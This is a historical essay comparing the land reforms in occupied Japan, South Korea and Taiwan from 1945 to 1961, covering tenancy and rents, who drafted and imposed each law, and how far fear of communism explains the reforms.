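# Land reform under occupation and external threat in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, 1945–1961

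## Landlords and tenants in 1945

Land reform changes by law who owns farmland and on what terms other people may work it. Between 1945 and the early 1960s, governments in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan carried out three of the most far-reaching land reforms in history outside the communist world. They bought rented fields from the owners, mostly by compulsion and at low prices, and sold them in instalments to the families already farming them. American forces occupied Japan and the southern half of Korea after Japan's surrender in August 1945. American officials later helped fund and supervise the reform in Taiwan, which the Chinese Nationalists ruled by then.

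### Tenancy and its measures

A tenant farms someone else's land and pays rent for it, while an owner-cultivator farms his own. Many families in all three places did both, and official statistics classed them as part-tenants or part-owners. The tenancy rate therefore depends on whether one counts land or households. In Japan at the end of the war, tenants worked a little under half the farmland, but about two-thirds of farm households rented some of the land they farmed.

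Most tenants paid in kind, handing over part of the harvest, usually rice, instead of money. Rent in kind can be a share of the harvest, so that landlord and tenant split the loss in a bad year, or a fixed quantity, so that the tenant bears all of it. If a field normally yields 100 sacks, the rent is 50, and the harvest falls to 70, a tenant on half shares keeps 35 sacks and a tenant on a fixed rent keeps 20.

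Most tenants in Japan paid a fixed rent. Kawano, in *Economic Significance of the Land Reform in Japan*, reports that the rent was a fixed quantity of the crop on 66 per cent of rented land, the cash value of a fixed quantity on 13 per cent, and a money rent on 20 per cent. Crop-sharing and all other arrangements covered less than 1 per cent. Fixed rent was also standard in Taiwan. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, trace the common description of the island's tenants as sharecroppers to a misreading of the leases. In Korea, according to Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*, tenants mostly paid a share of the crop, though some paid fixed rents and others renegotiated the rent every year.

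The Japanese law of 1946 would set different rules for absentee landlords, who lived outside the village where their rented land lay, and resident landlords, who lived in it.

The Japanese cho and the Korean chongbo are each 2.45 acres and the Taiwanese chia is 0.97 hectares, so all three are just under a hectare. A tan is a tenth of a cho. The average Japanese farm family farmed about one cho, when the average American farm covered some 155 acres, or more than sixty cho.

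### Where the tenancy came from

Tenancy in Japan was older than the modern state, but a new land tax made it more common. Before 1873 villages paid their taxes in rice, in proportion to the crop. The Meiji government, which had taken power in 1868, replaced this with a cash tax of 3 per cent of the assessed value of the land, and cut the rate to 2.5 per cent in 1877 after riots. The registered owner had to pay the tax whatever the harvest. In return he got a new legal title, which allowed him to sell or mortgage the land.

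The fixed cash tax was dangerous for small owners, who had to sell rice to pay it. When the price of rice fell, as it did in the deflation of 1881–1885, they had to sell more of their crop to pay the same tax. Many who could not pay lost their fields and became tenants. Landlords collected rent in rice and paid tax in money, so they gained whenever the price of rice rose. By the 1910s, according to Kawano's figures, tenants worked about 45 per cent of Japan's farmland, and the share hardly changed from then until the reform.

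Taiwan became a Japanese colony in 1895. Between 1898 and 1905 the colonial government carried out a cadastral survey, recording the boundaries and owners of each field, to settle property rights and collect tax. From 1900 it also built up a sugar industry, and Japanese sugar companies acquired a great deal of land. When the Japanese left in 1945, these holdings passed to the state, which then controlled about a fifth of the island's farmland.

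According to Lee's *Land Reform and Colonial Land Legislation in Korea, 1894–1910* (2014), Korean landowners before colonial rule proved ownership with private documents and private witnesses, sometimes under a proxy name, and the state did not guarantee ownership. Under Japanese rule, from 1910 to 1945, Japanese and Korean landlords bought land from small farmers, many of whom were selling to clear debts. Owner-farmers fell from 22.8 per cent of farm households in 1913 to 16.3 per cent in 1932, while households that rented all their land rose from 36.0 per cent in 1915 to 53.8 per cent in 1942.

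Shin, a severe critic of the colonial government, compiled these shares from its yearbooks and argues that it changed its counting method in 1932 to hide the decline of the owner-farmer. The change breaks the series, but it cannot account for the rise in tenancy, because the old method put tenants at 52.8 per cent in 1932 and the new one put them at 51.8 per cent. Shin also explains why the colonial authorities tolerated the rise. High rents paid in rice concentrated the crop in the hands of landlords, who could ship it, and by the 1930s Korea and Taiwan together supplied nearly all of Japan's rice imports.

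### How many rented, and what they paid

The best figures for Japan come from two counts. On 23 November 1945 tenants worked 2.37 million of the country's 5.16 million cho, or 45.9 per cent. On 26 April 1946, according to *Land Reform in Japan* (Grad 1948), 28.7 per cent of farm households were full tenants and another 38.4 per cent rented part of their land, a total of 67.1 per cent. Full tenants included families who owned up to a tenth of the land they farmed, so "landless", as writers often call them, is slightly too strong. Families who rented less than a tenth of their land counted as owners, so Grad put the true share of farmers who depended to some extent on rented land at 70 per cent or more.

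Korea had the highest tenancy rate of the three. In 1942 full tenants and part-tenants together made up 77.7 per cent of farm households. Some sources give figures above 80 per cent, but Shin's series exceeds 80 per cent only if it includes the 3.1 per cent of households who lived by farm labour. His numbers cover the whole peninsula, however, and the rate in the south alone quite possibly exceeded 80 per cent, because most of the paddy was there and landlords held a larger share of the paddy (two-thirds in 1930) than of the dry fields (nearly half).

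The Taiwanese statistics need the most care. Wen's *Land Reform in Taiwan* gives the official breakdown for 1948 as 33.0 per cent owners, 24.1 per cent part-owners, 36.1 per cent tenants and 6.8 per cent farm hands. A 1951 government paper, printed in the official magazine Taiwan Review as *Rent Reduction and Land Purchase Program in Taiwan* (1952), gives 35 per cent owners, 26 per cent part-owners and 39 per cent tenants, which are the 1948 shares recalculated without farm hands. The same paper puts 56 per cent of farmland under tenants, a figure that appears to come from a Japanese survey of 1939, which found 56.3 per cent. By 1949 the official figure was 41.2 per cent, with another 8.4 per cent under public enterprises and government offices. The 1939 survey did not list public land separately, so part of the fall probably reflects a change in categories.

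Rents were about half the crop or more everywhere. Kawano puts Japanese rents before the reform at around 50 per cent, and Williamson (1951), in *Land Reform in Japan*, at 50 to 70 per cent. Williamson had been deputy chief of the occupation's agriculture division and was defending its work, so the upper end of his range may be too high, and the commonly cited "50 to 60 per cent" is a fair reading of the two estimates. In Korea the average was 55 to 60 per cent, and in 1930 almost half of all tenants also paid the land tax that their landlords owed.

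Taiwanese rents under Japanese rule were about 50 per cent on paddy and 35 per cent on dry land. The often-quoted average of 56.8 per cent comes from a household survey taken in 1948, when conditions were worse than was normal under colonial rule. War had disrupted farming, and on Wen's figures the number of farm families had grown by over 40 per cent since the early 1940s while farmland had barely grown. Rents reached 70 per cent in some counties.

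All these percentages are of the gross crop. Tenants still had to supply the fertiliser and tools, and in Taiwan the farm buildings as well. Many also had to borrow. Grad estimated that in Japan in 1937, rent and the interest on debts that tenancy forced on poor farmers together took about 28 per cent of the value of all agricultural output, including that of farmers who rented no land. His interest figure is rough, but rent alone made up nearly two-thirds of the total.

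### How secure a tenant was

Japanese leases were seldom written and usually specified only the rent. Each covered a single parcel, on average about a twentieth of a cho, and tenants bid against one another for each parcel. The law let landlords evict at will, but according to Grad, custom barred them from evicting tenants or raising the rent above the normal level, and required them to reduce the rent when the crop partly failed. In return, tenants owed landlords a deference that Grad compares to serfdom. Most tenants rented from several landlords at once, but this gave them no leverage because an insult to one landlord offended all the others.

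The uncertainty affected what tenants planted. Fruit trees and tea bushes take years to repay their cost, and a tenant who lost his field had no right to compensation. In 1929 tenants worked 55 per cent of Japan's paddy but only about a quarter of its orchards and tea plantations. They put their money into fertiliser, which pays off within the season.

*The Fable of Land Reform*, a dissenting study of the occupation's programme, argues that landlords wanted the power to evict because a lease was a form of credit. On this view, a villager with money could have lent it to farmers directly, but securing a loan took legal skill that few local notables had, whereas a landlord could remove a tenant who did not pay. This fits Grad's remark that the landlord and the moneylender were often the same man. The argument bears on the unresolved dispute over whether abolishing leases harmed farming. Tenants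 were no safer on this account, because the landlord's security for the credit was his power to evict them.

In Taiwan, nine in ten leases were verbal. Many had no fixed term, and a 1955 article in Taiwan Today reported that others came up for renewal every year. Landlords commonly asked for a deposit equal to a year's rent, and sometimes for a year or two of rent in advance. Tenants spoke of "iron-clad" rent, which they owed in full even if the crop failed. Wen took this account from the provincial land bureau, which was then enforcing lower rents and had good reason to collect the worst cases. But Wolf Ladejinsky, an American agricultural economist who had helped design the Japanese reform, toured the island in 1949 and ranked the average tenant's farmyard among the worst he had seen in Asia or the Middle East. Wen, however, thought that Taiwanese peasants lived better than those on the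 Chinese mainland.

The police and courts sided with landlords against Korean tenants who resisted. Group disputes over tenancy rose from 15 in 1920 to 31,799 in 1937, and Shin writes that the colonial authorities consistently settled them in the landlord's favour. In 1930, by the government's own count, 68 per cent of tenants and 18 per cent of owner-farmers usually went hungry in the spring, before the new harvest. The owner-farmers went hungry because their farms were too small.

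### Small landlords

Landlords in East Asia mostly owned small holdings rather than great estates. In Japan in 1940 only 45,784 people owned ten cho or more, and ten cho was less than a sixth of the size of the average American farm. A further 106,493 owned between five and ten cho, and a few owned as much as 1,500. More than two million people owned less than half a cho each. Hundreds of thousands of these were landlords themselves, such as a farmer who took a job in the city and let his neighbour work his fifth of a cho.

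Taiwan was similar. When the government made landlords and tenants sign new leases in 1949, about 100,000 landowning families were renting roughly 256,000 chia to some 300,000 tenant families, an average of three tenant families and two and a half chia per landlord. Ownership in Korea was more unequal, with landlords making up 3.6 per cent of households in 1930.

Although their holdings were modest, Japanese landlords served as mayors and as members of the prefectural assemblies and both houses of the Diet, the national parliament, because they commanded their tenants' votes. Reformers therefore faced a large and well-connected class, and a law aimed only at big estates would have missed most of the rented land.

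### Governments and laws after the surrender

General Douglas MacArthur governed Japan as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), an abbreviation also used for his headquarters. He worked through the existing Japanese cabinet and Diet, so the land reform there was made through Japanese laws.

An American military government ruled Korea south of the 38th parallel directly from 8 September 1945 until 15 August 1948, when it handed power to the new Republic of Korea. It took over the formerly Japanese-owned land, about 13 per cent of the south's farmland.

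Taiwan went to the Republic of China, the one-party state of Chiang Kai-shek and his Kuomintang, or KMT. Relations with the islanders worsened quickly. After an uprising that began on 28 February 1947, the KMT sent troops from the mainland, killed thousands of people and imposed martial law. In 1949 it lost the mainland to the communists and retreated to the island with around a million soldiers and refugees. The Sino-American Joint Commission on Rural Reconstruction (JCRR), which the United States funded, helped it carry out land reform there.

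The Japanese dates in the table come from Grad and Williamson, nearly all the Korean dates from Shin, and the Taiwanese dates from Wen, Taiwan Review, and Kim and Wang. Sources give two dates for the Korean act. The National Assembly passed a bill in April 1949, but the government sent it back because it could not afford to pay landlords more than it would collect from tenants. A study guide by Fiveable dates the act to 21 June 1949, while Shin says the government promulgated it on 10 March 1950. The two dates are consistent if the March text is a revision of the June one.

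| Place | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 December 1945 | SCAP directs the government to submit a land reform programme by 15 March 1946 |
| Japan | 29 December 1945 | The Diet enacts a first law with a ceiling of five cho, which stays a dead letter |
| Japan | 21 October 1946 | Second law: absentee landlords must sell all their land, and resident landlords may keep about one cho of rented land (four in Hokkaido) |
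| Japan | 31 March 1950 | Deadline for registering the transfers |
| Japan | 11 September 1950 | Cabinet Order 288 frees land prices and replaces state purchase with compulsory sales between individuals |
| South Korea | 5 October 1945 | Ordinance 9 caps rent at one-third of the crop |
| South Korea | 22 March 1948 | Ordinance 173 opens the sale of former Japanese land to tenants |
| South Korea | 27 April 1949 | The National Assembly passes a land reform bill |
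| South Korea | 21 June 1949 | Land Reform Act, first version |
| South Korea | 10 March 1950 | Revised act, with a ceiling of three chongbo; the government starts work on 10 April |
| Taiwan | April–August 1949 | Rent reduction: a cap of 37.5 per cent of the standard yield, with written leases of at least six years |
| Taiwan | May 1951 | The Nationalist government approves rules for selling public land to tenants |
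| Taiwan | 1953 | Land-to-the-Tiller Act: the state buys private land above a ceiling and resells it to tenants |

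## Who ordered each reform, and how far it was imposed

A reform was imposed to the extent that it would not have taken the form it did without an outsider's coercive power. The United States had troops in Japan and Korea and paid for much of the work in Taiwan, but this does not prove that it imposed all three reforms. Judging how far each was imposed means asking who drafted the law, who could have vetoed it, and what would have happened without the outsider. The answer to the last question is usually guesswork. Japan is a partial exception, because its government wrote its own land reform bill before the Americans had told it exactly what they wanted.

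### Japan's own bill

In October 1945 the prime minister, Baron Shidehara, called on MacArthur, who told him that a democratic Japan needed agrarian reform. Grad dates the start of the reform to this visit. The agriculture ministry then drafted a bill under Hiroo Wada, one of its officials. SCAP may have already been helping at this stage, since on 14 November the *Wanganui Chronicle* (1945), a New Zealand newspaper, described the bill as "drafted with Allied Headquarters aid".

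A Japanese business paper summarised the draft a week later, and an English version survives in SCAP's *Press translations [Japan]. Economic Series 0042* (1945). Under the draft, village committees would choose which land to sell to tenants, and prefectural governors could compel landlords who refused. Tenants could borrow the purchase price and repay it over 24 years, and those who kept renting would pay their rent in cash. The agriculture minister, Matsumura, at first wanted landlords to keep an average of only 1.5 cho, but his officials preferred three.

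Matsumura took the three-cho version to the cabinet on 20 November, and the other ministers insisted on five. By contemporary estimates, the higher limit cut the land available to tenants from 1.5 million to 0.95 million cho, out of 2.6 million cho of rented land. The Mainichi newspaper complained that the five-cho limit would let landowners remain the "leading class in villages".

Grad thought even 0.95 million was optimistic. The limit applied to each person, so a family could divide its land among its members and keep all of it. A landlord who lived in the next village did not count as an absentee. Landlords and tenants would negotiate most sales directly, but the landlord could usually name his terms.

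The Diet tried to weaken the bill further. The Progressives and Liberals, the two conservative parties that dominated it, wanted to let landlords keep more than five cho in "exceptional cases" and go on collecting rent in rice if the tenant agreed, though few tenants could have refused. The Progressives also got the government to raise the rate for converting rice rents into cash from 55 yen to 75 yen per koku (about 180 litres). Only the Socialists backed the ministry's original three cho. Two newspaper items of 14 December, in SCAP's *Press translations [Japan]. Social Series 0092* (1945), help explain the resistance. The Yomiuri accused landowning members of sabotaging the bill, and the Asahi listed some of their holdings, including 267 cho in Hokkaido belonging to Ichiro Hatoyama, the Liberal leader.

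The Yomiuri also asked farmers what they thought. A tenant in Nagoya wanted the limit returned to three cho. A tenant in Yamanashi, a prefecture of small landowners, said hardly any tenants there would get land under a five-cho limit. In Fukushima and Gunma, tenants reported that landlords were already demanding their fields back.

### The memorandum of 9 December 1945

In a memorandum of 9 December, while the bill was still before the lower house, SCAP (1945) ordered the government to submit a programme of rural land reform by 15 March 1946. The programme had to transfer land from absentee owners to the people working it, and let tenants buy land from owners who did not farm, in instalments that matched the tenants' income. It also had to protect new owners from returning to tenancy, through cheap credit, stable crop prices and farmers' cooperatives.

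SCAP described its purpose as destroying "the economic bondage which has enslaved the Japanese farmer". But it set no land ceiling, no price beyond "equitable rates", and no date for finishing the transfers. The Japanese had to guess what would satisfy SCAP, which could reject their proposals.

Washington did not order Japan's land reform. Robert Fearey, a young State Department official who had worked on wartime planning for the occupation, described the reform's origins at a 1978 symposium, published as the MacArthur Memorial's *The Occupation of Japan* (1980). He had noticed that the planners were ignoring agriculture, and he wrote a study of the farm problem with advice from Ladejinsky. Senior Japan specialists such as Eugene Dooman were sceptical because they feared that an imposed programme would disrupt farming and the United States would have to bring more food into Japan. After the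 surrender Fearey took the study to Tokyo, where MacArthur's political adviser passed it on. MacArthur read it and sent two colonels to Fearey to start work on a directive.

Fearey was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, and his study was not the memorandum's only source. Williamson traces the memorandum to a team that had worked on Japanese farming in California before the surrender and to further study in Tokyo that autumn. The blog post *In regard to McArthur's SCAP special staff sections* (2020), which quotes Takemae's history of the occupation, adds that MacArthur gave the task to his Civil Information and Education Section because the Natural Resources Section was slow. The memorandum does carry the initials CIE. It seems likely that the experts had most of the content ready and that Fearey's study persuaded MacArthur to act on it.

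The same post lists Andrew Grajdanzev among those who helped draft SCAP's programme. He is almost certainly the Andrew Grad who wrote the fullest early article on the reform, so Grad was describing his own side's work when he credited SCAP with nearly all of the reform.

But a Japanese press commentary of 16 December, in *Press translations [Japan]. Economic Series 0084* (1945), also attributed the first bill's passage through the lower house with only slight amendment largely to SCAP's directive. Grad thought that members hoped the bill would appease SCAP. The Diet enacted it on 29 December (SCAP's own records give the 28th), but SCAP refused to accept it as an answer to the memorandum.

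### Bargaining over the second law

The government submitted its answer in March 1946, keeping the five-cho limit, and SCAP rejected that too. According to Grad, SCAP sent the ministry an unpublished list of required changes in May. It also put the plan before the Allied Council for Japan, an advisory body in Tokyo with one member each from the United States, the Soviet Union, China and the British Commonwealth.

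The Commonwealth's member was an Australian, William Macmahon Ball. *Ball to Department of External Affairs* (1946) reports that on 29 May, after two working days with the papers, he suggested cutting the limit from five cho to three "or possibly less". Within two weeks he had moved to one cho. In *Ball to Evatt*, a cable to his minister, he estimated that tenants could buy less than 20 per cent of the land they rented under the government's plan, and nearly 70 per cent under a one-cho limit. He added that SCAP's agrarian experts were deeply dissatisfied with the government's plan and substantially agreed with his. The Soviet member wanted to confiscate land above a certain area. The press report *JAPANESE LAND* recorded on 17 June that the council had rejected this and approved the Commonwealth plan.

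It is unclear who first thought of the one-cho limit. Grad says that SCAP's May list already contained almost all of Ball's suggestions, and that the public credited Ball because the council's discussion was widely known in Japan while the list stayed secret. According to another account, SCAP's agriculture staff had been thinking of about three cho until the council proposed one. Ball wrote in a second cable to the Department of External Affairs (1946) that SCAP told the government to prepare a new bill incorporating his proposals and helped to draft it. Ball and Grad each had reason to claim the idea for his own side. In either case, the proposal came from foreigners, and the Japanese cabinet treated it as an order.

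SCAP approved the new plan in July 1946, and it became law on 21 October. Grad writes that Japanese officials and Diet members made practically all the changes at the insistence of SCAP's experts, in "endless conferences", and that the Diet understood it had to pass the result.

| | December 1945 | October 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Absentee landlords | Must sell, but an owner in a neighbouring village is not an absentee | Must sell everything outside their own village |
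| Resident landlords | Keep up to five cho each | Keep about one cho of rented land (four in Hokkaido) |
| Method of sale | Mostly direct negotiation, with farm associations buying some land | The state buys the land and resells it to tenants |
| Village land commission | Five tenants, five owner-cultivators, five landlords, three others | Five tenants, two owner-cultivators, three landlords, three others |
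| Evictions and sales after the plan became public | No remedy | Ownership judged as of 23 November 1945 |
| Time allowed | Five years | About two years, to the end of 1948 |
| Land likely to reach tenants | 0.95 million cho at most | About two million cho |

The second law required landlords to sell their land to the state, which then sold it to the tenants. Under the first law, a landlord could have bargained with his own tenant or waited.

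SCAP kept up the pressure after the law had passed. On 4 February 1948 it ordered the ministry to have the commissions buy all remaining land "without delay", despite pressure groups' efforts to stop them, and told the government to prosecute anyone who obstructed the reform by bribery or intimidation (SCAP 1948). Earlier, in October 1946, the New York Herald Tribune had reported that many large landowners were grateful to the Americans for refusing the "extremely cruel" programme of the Soviet and British members.

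### Did Japanese officials get what they already wanted?

There is a good case that Japan's agriculture ministry used the occupation to pass its own policy. Its officials had been trying to protect tenants since before the war, and the 1946 reform amended a land law of 1938. Wartime rice controls had already weakened the landlords. By the end of 1945 the state was paying 300 yen per koku to the farmer who grew the rice, but only 55 to the landlord who received it as rent.

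The strongest evidence of the ministry's part in the reform is its own draft of November 1945, where the price formula and credit terms originated. The draft set the price of land at about 40 times the officially registered value for paddy and 48 times for dry fields. Tenants could borrow for 24 years at 3.5 per cent, of which the state would cover 0.3. Williamson gives the terms of the finished reform as 40 and 48 times the registered rent, with 24 annual instalments at 3.2 per cent. Williamson also claims that earlier Japanese attempts at reform had left out compulsory sale, which may be true of the pre-war programmes, but the November draft included it. Matsumura's first proposed limit of 1.5 cho was much closer to the final limit than to the cabinet's. Wada, who had directed the first draft, was agriculture minister when the second bill passed.

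The ministry could not get its policy past the cabinet, let alone the Diet. The cabinet immediately overrode it on the ceiling, and Matsumura then defended the five-cho limit in the Diet, saying that "too great an increase in small farms" would not necessarily be welcome. He also said the policy was meant to send absentee owners back to farm their land, which would have meant evicting the tenants already there. The ministry's draft came after MacArthur's talk with Shidehara. An official Japanese history, *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, describes the reform as implemented by order of MacArthur's headquarters.

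The agriculture ministry and SCAP both shaped Japan's land reform. The ministry supplied the price, the loans and a staff that knew the land records. SCAP supplied the one-cho limit, compulsory purchase by the state and the short deadline, and ensured that the Diet would not reject the law. Without SCAP, the officials would have had a smaller reform or none. Grad's estimates imply that the first law would have transferred at most 37 per cent of rented land. Ball put the share below 20 per cent, and a British member of parliament, in Hansard's *HC Deb 27 January 1947 vol 432 c588* (1947), put it below 30.

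The Diet of December 1945 had been elected during the war, which weakens this counterfactual. Two landowners told the Yomiuri that the bill should wait for a new Diet. But the Liberals and Progressives won about half the seats in the election of April 1946, so a freely elected Diet would probably not have gone much further.

Grad pressed this point in 1948 because Japanese legislators might undo the reform after the occupation ended if SCAP had forced it on them.

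### South Korea: an American sale and a Korean law

The Americans governed southern Korea directly and could have decreed a land reform within weeks of landing, but they took two and a half years to order a partial one. They capped rents in October 1945, though they kept the land Japanese owners had held and rented it out through the New Korea Company. In early 1946 American economic advisers proposed selling this land to its tenants, and the occupation authorities shelved the plan. They left wider reform to an interim legislature, half of whose members they had appointed. A bill that also covered Korean landlords reached the legislature in 1947 but failed because conservative members stayed away.

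On 22 March 1948, seven weeks before the first general election, the military government issued an ordinance to sell the formerly Japanese-owned land. No Korean body voted on it. But the ordinance took nothing from Korean landlords, because the land had already been lost by its Japanese owners, most of whom had left the country.

Historians have usually seen the sale as a stopgap response to the communists' free distribution of land in the north. Kim (2016), in *Land reform in South Korea under the U.S. military occupation, 1945–1948*, argues that the Americans seriously wanted to give land to the tillers, both to stop communism and to prepare the south for democracy. Kim blames Korean politics for the partial result: communist activity was strong at the start of the occupation, and uncompromising conservatives had gained ground by the end. This explanation fits the fate of the 1947 bill,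 but the military government could legislate by ordinance, and Kim's account does not explain why it deferred to the conservatives in the legislature. The most likely reason is that it needed their support against the left.

Kim also argues that the sale pushed the new republic towards its own reform by setting a precedent and guidelines for parcel size, price and payment schedule. The military government had charged tenants three times the annual crop, but the republic eventually settled on one and a half times.

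The assembly elected in May 1948 wrote into the constitution that farmland should go to the people who farmed it. After that, landlord members could not easily oppose reform itself, so they fought over compensation and delay instead. Many of them belonged to the Korea Democratic Party, which had helped make Syngman Rhee president and then quarrelled with him over cabinet posts. Rhee appointed Cho Bong-am, a former communist, as his first agriculture minister. Cho's ministry drafted a bill that paid landlords one and a half times the annual crop. The assembly committee handling the bill wanted to pay twice as much, and a group of younger reformist members helped bring the figure back down.

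The government objected to the cost of the April 1949 bill, which delayed the act until June, and the assembly revised the act in March 1950. Rhee then pressed officials to start in time for the spring planting. He had political reasons to hurry, since the reform weakened the party that had become his main opposition and gave a large class of voters reason to be grateful to him.

American officials favoured the act, and South Korea depended on American aid. But the Americans had no vote in the assembly and could no longer issue ordinances. The Koreans argued over the terms for a year and a half, a freedom Japan's Diet did not have with the second law.

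### Taiwan: an outside government with American advisers

The KMT had promised land to the tiller since the 1920s but had done little about it on the mainland, where many of its officers and local supporters were landlords. In Taiwan few of its leaders owned any land. Chen Cheng, a general who became governor of the island in January 1949, ordered the rent cap that spring. He had tried to reduce rents in a mainland province during the war with Japan. The cap of 37.5 per cent came from an old party formula that took a quarter off a rent of half the crop.

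Taiwanese landlords had few ways to resist under martial law, only two years after the killings of 1947. The national legislature had come over from the mainland, so hardly any of its members represented Taiwan. Landlords sat in the provincial assembly, which could criticise government bills but not block them.

The United States took part mainly through the JCRR, which Congress had provided for in its 1948 aid to China. The commission had three Chinese and two American members, and it moved to Taiwan as the mainland fell. It advised on policy, helped to train the staff who carried out the rent reduction, and paid for the survey of 1951–52 that matched each plot of land to its owner. The government could not have enforced a land ceiling without that survey, because a landlord with fields in several townships appeared in several registers. The commission could withhold money but could not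 make law.

Ladejinsky had less authority behind him in Taiwan than in Japan, where he had belonged to a headquarters that could reject a cabinet's bill. His work on the Japanese reform had made him famous almost at once and brought requests for advice from many other countries (Walinsky 1977). In Taiwan, the state-owned Taiwan Sugar Corporation had taken over the Japanese sugar estates and did not want to give them up for sale to tenants. Ladejinsky had to appeal to Chiang Kai-shek himself, and the company kept large estates long after the reform.

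### Ranking the three

Applied to each measure separately, the test gives these answers.

| Measure | Who drafted it | Who could veto it | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1946 law | The agriculture ministry, with SCAP's experts dictating the main changes | SCAP | A law covering about a third of rented land at most, and perhaps none |
| South Korea, 1948 sale | The US military government | The US military government | The land would have waited for the republic's own reform |
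| South Korea, 1949 act | The agriculture ministry and the assembly | The assembly, and to a lesser extent the president | Probably a similar act, perhaps later |
| Taiwan, 1949–1953 | KMT officials, with advice from the JCRR | Chiang Kai-shek | Without American aid, the rent cap and a slower transfer of land; without the KMT, far less |

Japan's reform was by far the most heavily imposed by a foreign power. South Korea's comes second because of the 1948 sale under American occupation, although that covered only about an eighth of the south's farmland and the 1949 act was largely the Koreans' own. Taiwan's comes last because the KMT began its rent reduction in April 1949, when the United States was close to abandoning it and more than a year before the Korean War brought American protection back. American money probably mattered more to the 1953 sale of private land, which needed the land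 survey, than to the rent reduction.

Taiwanese landlords could reasonably have objected to this ranking, because to them the KMT was an outsider that had arrived with its own army and answered to nobody on the island. If the KMT is counted as an outside power, Taiwan's reform was the most imposed of the three. Japanese officials wrote much of their country's law, and Japanese parties could debate the first version in public. In Taiwan, the KMT drafted the reform and nobody else could stop it. A legislature chosen by the islanders, with landlords as well placed as they were in Japan, would probably not have passed it. The KMT also stayed in power and could keep enforcing its reform, whereas the occupation of Japan ended in 1952.

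## What the communist threat explains

The usual explanation for the three reforms is that the governments behind them were afraid of communism. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists’ Own Medicine*, treat stopping its spread as a central aim of the land reforms that non-communist Asia attempted after 1945, whether the United States ran them, paid for them or only gave advice. The argument has three premises:

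1. Communists won peasants over by promising them land.
2. American officials and local rulers saw this and feared that they would lose the countryside too.
3. They therefore imposed losses on landlords that they would otherwise have refused to impose.

Documents can support the first two premises directly. The third is a claim about what governments would have done if they had felt safe, so the evidence for it has to come from the order of events and from other countries that faced similar threats.

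### Free land in North Korea

The nearest example was across the 38th parallel, in northern Korea, which Soviet troops had occupied in August 1945 and where they had promoted the communist Kim Il-sung as leader. About three-quarters of the population lived by farming. In *Land Reform, Collectivisation and the Peasants in North Korea*, Chong-Sik Lee (1963) argues that the Soviet authorities used land reform to win support for a government they had chosen.

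On 5 March 1946 the government in northern Korea confiscated, without payment, the land of Japanese owners, "national traitors", absentee landlords, and landlords and religious bodies with more than five chongbo. It also took any land that owners regularly rented out, including the rented fields of small landlords. Tenants, farm labourers and poor owners received the land free, and the government cancelled their debts to landlords. They could not sell, rent out or mortgage the land. Tenants who had paid 50 to 60 per cent of the crop in rent now paid a quarter of it in tax.

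The North Korean government reported taking 1,000,325 chongbo of land and giving 981,390 to 724,522 families, or about 1.35 chongbo each. Around 86 per cent of the land taken came from Korean landlords and only 10 per cent from Japanese owners, whereas the American sale in the south two years later covered only Japanese land. North Korea's state news agency claims that the redistribution took about twenty days (KCNA 2010).

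Kim Il-sung reported that party members from poor peasant families rose from 105,000 in July 1946 to 374,000 in March 1948. This seems to be good support for the first premise, but joining the ruling party was also prudent. Lee bases his account of the villages on a novel by Hwang Sun-won, who fled south in May 1946. In the novel, tenants at first thought that taking land without paying for it was robbery, but they cooperated once they saw that the landlords were finished. Party officials confiscated the largest holdings first, so smaller landlords could hope to escape. A novel is weak evidence of what most peasants felt. The Soviet army had also put the communists in power before they gave out any land, so the episode shows how giving out land could strengthen a communist government but not how it could bring one to power.

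China is a better example, because the communists there promised land, and often redistributed it, while they were still fighting for power. Historians also blame the KMT's defeat on inflation, corruption and military mistakes, and nobody can say exactly how much the promise of land contributed. But the argument about fear requires only that the KMT thought the promise had been decisive.

### The reasons officials gave

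Ladejinsky had personal reasons for believing it. He was born in Ukraine in 1899, and the Bolsheviks expropriated his family's property. In 1921 he walked out of Soviet territory into Romania. Walinsky, who edited his papers, writes that Ladejinsky knew how strongly Lenin's promise of land had drawn peasants to the revolution, and that the state had then forced them onto collective farms.

In a 1950 article Ladejinsky argued that only "timely reforms", made before peasants took the land for themselves, could stop the communists in Asia. He expected a farmer who owned his land, or was reasonably satisfied as a tenant, to defend the existing order because he had a stake in it. Elsewhere he wrote of stealing the communists' thunder. In January 1951 Henry Bennett, the first head of Point Four, President Truman's programme of aid to poor countries, promised a "capitalistic type of land reform"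 to counter the communist version.

Chiang Kai-shek made the same point to senior KMT members on 1 February 1951. Chiang and colleagues report that he told them to study how the communists had beaten the KMT on the mainland and to give the communists "a taste of their own medicine". The rent cap was already 22 months old, so the speech cannot show why the reform began. But the communists had destroyed much of the KMT's best army by the time Chen Cheng became governor in January 1949, so party leaders already had reason to be frightened.

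Ladejinsky wrote in *Agrarian Reform in Asia* (1964) that the KMT's belief about why it had lost the mainland was crucial to the reform in Taiwan, but might not have been enough without Chen Cheng's personal determination. Kim and Wang write that the KMT also feared the urban elites who had led the 1947 uprising, and needed supporters on the island outside that group. It would have had this reason for reform even if the communists had lost the civil war.

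Most of these statements date from 1950 or later, when an official who wanted money for land reform had a strong reason to describe it as a weapon against communism. *The greatest good for the greatest number*, a dissertation on American policy from 1945 to 1969, argues that the policymakers also wanted equal landownership for its own sake and shared Thomas Jefferson's ideal of a nation of small independent farmers. Ladejinsky seems to have held both views sincerely, and his writings do not show which of them alone would have been enough for him to support reform.

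### Japan's reform began too early

MacArthur received Fearey's study on 26 October 1945, while the State Department was still undecided about land reform, and issued his directive on 9 December. Truman did not publicly commit the United States to helping governments resist communism until March 1947, five months after Japan's second land law.

SCAP's stated purpose in 1945 was to end feudal oppression and strengthen democracy. The Japanese press took up the same language, and *Future of Japanese Agriculture Hopeful*, a 1945 editorial in Nagoya's *Chubu Nippon Shimbun*, welcomed the directive as the emancipation of a peasantry that had suffered for centuries. The Americans had just fought Japan and wanted to remove the causes of its militarism. The Association for Asian Studies' *Debating the Allied Occupation of Japan, Part Two* accepts that rural poverty and deference to authority had helped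 to legitimise the militarists, but argues that the left overstated the connection.

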